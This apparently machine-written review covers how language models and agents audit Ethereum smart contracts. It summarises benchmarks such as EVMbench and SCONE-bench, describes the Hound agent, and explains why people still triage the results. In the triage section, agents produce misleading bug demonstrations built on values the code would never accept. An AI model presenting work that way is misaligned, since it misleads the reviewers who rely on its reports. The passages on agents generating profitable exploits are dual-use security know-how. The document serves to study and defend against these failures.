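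GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 63%. The researchers count a property that holds as a "positive", so what they call a false positive is a missed bug. GPT-5 missed 32 of 341 violations (9%) and raised a false alarm on 24 of the 326 properties that held (7%). On the questions it answered (all but 11), GPT-4 missed 39% of the violations and raised a false alarm on 34% of the properties that held. GPT-5's precision was 82% on a contract that divides payments between shareholders, although Bartoletti and colleagues write that it scored over 85% on every measure for every kind of contract. GPT-4 answered only 55% of the questions about the shareholder contract correctly, and random guessing would get about half.

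GPT-5 was also more accurate than two symbolic tools, SolCMC and the Certora Prover. Like Mythril, they turn code into formulas for a solver, but they check properties that the user writes in a formal language. Certora's language could express 494 of the 667 tasks. Certora was right on 77% of those, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 66% for GPT-4. SolCMC could express 254 tasks and left 48 of them unanswered. It was right on 81% of the rest, while GPT-5 was right on 90% of all 254. GPT-5 did equally well on properties that the tools could not express. The researchers did not test Mythril.

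Answering these questions is easier than auditing, because someone else has already thought of the property to check. A model could do well here and still fail to notice that a fee was ten times too high if nobody asked about the fee. The researchers assessed GPT-5's counterexamples by reading its descriptions of transactions, and they suggest asking for scripts that would run the attack.

Bartoletti and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the properties from two real audits by Certora. In 12 cases GPT-5's answer differed from Certora's because the English description in the report didn't match the formal property Certora had checked, for instance where one used "less than" and the other "at most". Each time, GPT-5's answer was correct for the description. GPT-5 also missed three violations and made four errors with numbers in scientific notation.

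Combining an LLM with a symbolic tool could cover some of the weaknesses of each, but only if the model checks the tool's reports. Susan and colleagues gave their models reports from Slither, which looks for known patterns in source code. Balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, but the models often adopted Slither's findings with little scrutiny, even when prompted to try to disprove them. GPT-5 was more useful with Certora, which sometimes reports a dangerous state that the contract can never reach. The researchers asked GPT-5 to find a sequence of transactions leading from the contract's launch to each reported state. It did so in every case but one, which they could not settle by hand either.

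## Mueller's audit agent and tests on whole projects

Most tests on labelled bugs give the model one contract at a time, and in some the researchers also supply the property to check. A real project can have thousands of lines across many files, and its auditor has to decide where to look. To audit such projects, Mueller built Hound, an open-source agent that chooses which piece of code to open next.

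### How Hound follows up a suspicion

Suppose a savings project lets its administrator freeze accounts that hold stolen money. Customers can withdraw their money, claim interest, or migrate their balance to a newer version of the contract. The withdrawal and interest functions reject frozen accounts, but the programmer forgot that check in the migrate function. Someone who read the migrate function alone would see nothing wrong.

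Hound first cuts the source code into slices and asks an LLM to draw graphs of the project. One graph covers the overall architecture, and others cover particular aspects, such as who may do what or how money moves. The points in a graph represent functions, roles and stored data, and the lines represent relations such as "calls" or "guarded by". The model also attaches notes to the points about what the code does or what should be true. In the example, the permissions graph would connect the freeze check to withdrawals and interest but not to migration, and the model might add a note that frozen accounts cannot move money.

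A stronger, more expensive model, the Strategist, plans the investigation from the graphs and notes without seeing the code. At first, its plans aim to cover the whole project. Once Hound has visited about 90% of it, they focus on the most promising leads, especially contradictions where a lot of money is at stake. In this example, the Strategist could flag for investigation that migration moves money without a freeze check.

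A cheaper model, the Scout, then loads the migrate function and the code connected to it in the graph. Many other AI tools instead search for code that resembles the question, which can return a similar-looking function and miss the relevant one. When the Scout has gathered enough code, it returns to the Strategist, which proposes a hypothesis with a severity, its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1, such as 0.6.

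Hound stores the hypothesis between sessions and adjusts the confidence as it finds more evidence. If Hound finds that the newer contract blocks frozen accounts, the confidence falls, because the migration would fail and the money would stay where it is. If the newer contract has no such check, the confidence rises. Hound rejects any hypothesis whose confidence drops to 0.1 or below.

Finally, another model, the Finalizer, reads the relevant source files and confirms the bug, rejects it or leaves it open for a person to decide. Its verdict is based on reading the code, so a plausible mistake can get through every step. Hound can also miss a bug at the start. If the first model leaves migration out of the graphs, the Strategist won't find a contradiction in them.

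### Hound on 109 known issues

Mueller tested Hound on five projects from ScaBench, a collection of findings from real audits. Human auditors had listed 109 issues in those five projects. Mueller also ran a plain LLM analyser on the same code, and scored both tools with a program that matches their findings to the auditors' list. The program came from Nethermind, a blockchain software company.

| Project | Known issues | Plain analyser: matched / reports | Hound: matched / reports |
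|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Delegation | 17 | 0 / 10 | 2 / 42 |
| TN Contracts | 23 | 3 / 15 | 9 / 66 |
| Kinetiq | 25 | 3 / 22 | 5 / 128 |
| Lambowin | 14 | 2 / 14 | 5 / 54 |
| SecondSwap | 30 | 1 / 15 | 13 / 79 |
| Total | 109 | 9 / 76 | 34 / 369 |

Hound matched 34 of the 109 issues, a recall of 31.2%, while the plain analyser matched 9 (8.3%). Hound's precision was slightly lower, at 34 out of 369 reports (9.2%) against 9 out of 76 (11.8%). The text of Mueller's paper gives precisions of 9.3% and 12.2%, which rounding the table's figures can't explain, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

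Hound filed almost five times as many reports as the plain analyser, which may explain some of its higher recall. Nearly half of its extra matches came from one project, SecondSwap. Hound still had a clear lead on the other four projects, matching 21 of 79 issues (27%) to the plain analyser's 8 (10%), but this is a very small sample.

Hound filed 335 reports that matched no listed issue, or 67 per project. An auditor who spent half an hour on each would need more than 33 hours per project. Some may describe real bugs that the human auditors missed. Others are probably near-duplicates, since Mueller plans to improve how Hound removes them. He also acknowledges that Hound produces many plausible hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. He aimed to cut the number of reports to eight per match, which would still leave seven out of eight unmatched.

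Mueller was also testing his own tool, Hound, and he may have had ties to the benchmark, ScaBench. His paper lists Hound's code under the GitHub organisation that hosts ScaBench, although the preprint record he posted lists it under his personal account.

Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a rival agent called Heimdallr, got very different results in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*. In their tests, Hound detected 20% of a set of major past attacks. On 30 projects from Sherlock's audit contests, it found only 0.64% of the listed issues, with a precision of 19.8%. They concluded that Hound reports a bug only when it is very confident, but in Mueller's test Hound filed an average of 74 reports per project. A likelier explanation is that the two tests ran or scored Hound differently, for instance if one counted only the findings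 that the Finalizer had confirmed.

Heimdallr found 79% of the contest issues with a precision of 53% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scoring favoured it, because Hu and colleagues checked its unmatched reports by hand and counted the real bugs as correct, a step they describe only for their own tool. Their test of Heimdallr's final check is more informative, because it compares the tool with itself. Without that check, Heimdallr found 92% of the issues with a precision of only 23%, so the check more than doubled precision but discarded about one in seven real findings.

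### Mueller's expectations in late 2025

Mueller gave his views in two interviews on the website of his employer, Sherlock, which sells an AI auditor. In the October interview, Sherlock quotes him as saying he had seen benchmarks in which models caught about a quarter of the bugs in audit contests. He thought AI was best at catching simpler bugs before a human audit, but he expected it to reach the level of a senior auditor "in the next few years". He thought the hard part was reasoning about how a particular system is meant to work, because the most critical bugs often depend on it.

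Sherlock's *Inside the Lab* (2025), the November interview, promoted version 2 of the company's AI auditor. Mueller said it found more high-impact bugs with fewer false positives and was approaching human-level performance, but he gave no figures. He still left triage, sorting the real and important findings from the rest, to people, and he expected humans to stay in charge for the foreseeable future. Sherlock also runs contests for human auditors, so it had a commercial interest in both the AI's progress and the continued need for people.

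He added that Sherlock was exploring symbolic execution, the method behind Mythril, and fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. In the Hound paper, Mueller wrote that the best contest auditors rely mainly on careful reading, and these tools can test the suspicions that reading produces. The paper had already proposed that the agent write and run such tests during an audit to rule out wrong hypotheses early. The November interview is Mueller's latest known statement on these questions.

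### The share of bugs that agents find

The best agents soon found more than a quarter of contest bugs. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, takes most of its bugs from such contests. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes separate tests for finding, fixing and exploiting the bugs. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 found the most bugs at launch, 45.6% of 120. However, EVMbench contains only high-severity bugs, and Mueller's figure of a quarter may have included less severe ones.

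The original test measured only recall, because OpenAI had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's other findings were false or were real bugs that humans had missed. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and also counted each model's reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 bugs (66%) with 274 reports, a precision of 29%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found 62 (52%) with 308 reports, a precision of 20%. Correct reports of milder bugs counted against the models, so the precision figures understate the share of reports that were real.

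GPT-5.5 did even better when the researchers gave it access to 83 "skills", folders of written instructions such as checklists and descriptions of known bugs. It found 97 bugs (81%), and its precision rose to 33%. Opus 4.8 had the same folders but never opened one, and it found 64 bugs, up from 62. A change of two bugs can therefore be chance, but GPT-5.5's gain of 18 is much harder to attribute to chance.

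EVMbench also assigns each bug the prize money it earned in its contest. Opus 4.8 found half of the bugs, but they accounted for only 26% of the prize money. Contests usually pay more for a serious bug that few people find, so the model was probably better at finding bugs that many humans had also found.

Apart from the risk of memorisation, these scores depend on an answer key that contains mistakes. OpenZeppelin reviewed the most recent audits in the set and found at least four bugs listed as serious that cannot be exploited. According to one entry, a user can cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. In fact, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, which makes the second fail, so an agent that read the code correctly would have lost a point for not reporting the bug.

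In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) collected 22 attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested, so that the models could not have memorised them. The best agent identified up to 65% of the bugs behind these attacks. Six of the attacks exploited common types of bug, such as missing access checks, which all or nearly all of the agents caught. The models' ranking changed so much between tests that Peng and colleagues did not consider it stable.

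The audit firm Dedaub ran a test closer to ordinary audit work. In *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026), Mansouri reports that the firm gave agents the code from eight of its own past audits without the reports. Each audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. On the six Solidity projects, the median agent found 45% of the 22 serious bugs, up from 23% in June. Together, the agents found 73%.

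The results on all eight projects, two of which used other languages, support Mueller's point about context. The agents together found 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity bugs but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Mansouri writes that the medium bugs they missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. The agents also found 16 bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, 2 of high and 14 of medium severity. Mansouri still concludes that AI should not yet audit alone.

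Dedaub sells audits, so that conclusion suits its business. Each agent ran only once, and on the Solidity projects a single bug changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. If Dedaub had already published any of the eight reports, they might also have been in the models' training data.

The same test gives evidence on whether elaborate systems like Hound are still worth building. In June, the best specialised agent found 40% of the serious Solidity bugs, while a plain model found 23%. In the autumn run, the figures were 60% and 45%, and a single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat every specialised agent from June. The extra structure still helped, but the heaviest system cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, against $13 to $22 for a single prompt.

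### From a suspected bug to a working attack

An attack that succeeds in a simulation is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a written report. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this check in SCONE-bench, Anthropic's set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of them (51%). On contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training cutoffs, three of the newest models together succeeded in 56% of cases, up from 2% a year earlier. This increase fits Mueller's view that progress was fast, although every contract in the set was already known to be vulnerable.

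Real auditors don't have that assurance. Xiao and colleagues spent $3,476 using GPT-5 to search 2,849 contracts for unreported bugs. It found two, and the attacks would have earned $3,694. The low cost makes such searches practical for defenders, but requiring a profitable attack excludes real bugs that only lock up money or miscalculate it.

Results for this task vary greatly with the test. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of the EVMbench attacks at launch (OpenAI's page now gives 71%). Peng and colleagues ran five agents on their 22 recent incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a complete, profitable attack. Their agents had no hints and had to gather information from a copy of the real blockchain, whereas EVMbench uses a clean local blockchain.

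*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used copies of real blockchains but told the agents which function was vulnerable and what type of bug it had. The best agent scored 43.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from those hints, which an auditor would not have, and some may come from memorisation, since the test set goes back to 2020.

In the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the attack in 99% of cases, but only 1% of them also let legitimate transactions through. An automatic check needs to test for both, because a contract can block an attack by refusing every transaction.

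### Triage by people

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, found that most of the work in using agents to find bugs was sorting the results. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how the foundation's security team ran groups of agents on the software behind the network, including some contracts. The agents found real bugs, one of which would have let an attacker crash a networking component remotely. But most of the possible bugs they reported were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Baxevanis gives no percentages, arguing that they would reveal more about the code than about the method.

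The team accepts a bug only if someone else can run a demonstration of it on the real code. A demonstration can still mislead, because an agent may construct an internal value by hand and show that it crashes a function, even though the code would reject that value earlier on every route open to an attacker. In the savings project, the equivalent would be testing migration with a frozen account that the contract had never allowed to hold money. The team therefore checks whether an attacker can reach the bug and what the attack would cost. A person makes the final decision, which is the role Mueller had predicted for humans.

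Trail of Bits reached a similar division of labour three years after it judged GPT-4 unable to reason about how functions affect one another. Guido reports in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* (March 2026) that on suitable projects the firm went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. AI is the first to find about 20% of the bugs the firm reports to clients, and an auditor validates each one. Guido runs the firm and was promoting its methods. He does not give the severity of the 200 bugs or the number of false reports that auditors discarded, so the increase may overstate the gain in security.

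### AI with fuzzing and symbolic execution

This work also supports Mueller's interest in combining AI with older tools. Baxevanis writes that agents are bad at finding bugs that depend on a sequence of steps, where each step is valid by itself but the sequence is harmful. His team has the agents suggest sequences for a conventional testing program to run. Heimdallr uses an LLM to turn suspicious arithmetic into formulas for Z3, the solver that Mythril also uses. Mythril appears in 10 of the 83 skills that Gao and colleagues collected, though this doesn't mean that the agents ran it.

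Agents can also build auditing tools. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a blockchain system with its own programming language and almost no tools. Over six months, agents wrote a decompiler, which turns low-level code into a more readable form, and a program that searches the code for suspicious patterns. They also built a mathematical model of the system in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

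The new tools exposed an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal customers' funds. The work in Lean produced 95 proofs that parts of Miden's core library behave correctly. An auditor still has to decide whether each proof covers the right property, because a proof can be valid without showing anything useful about the code.
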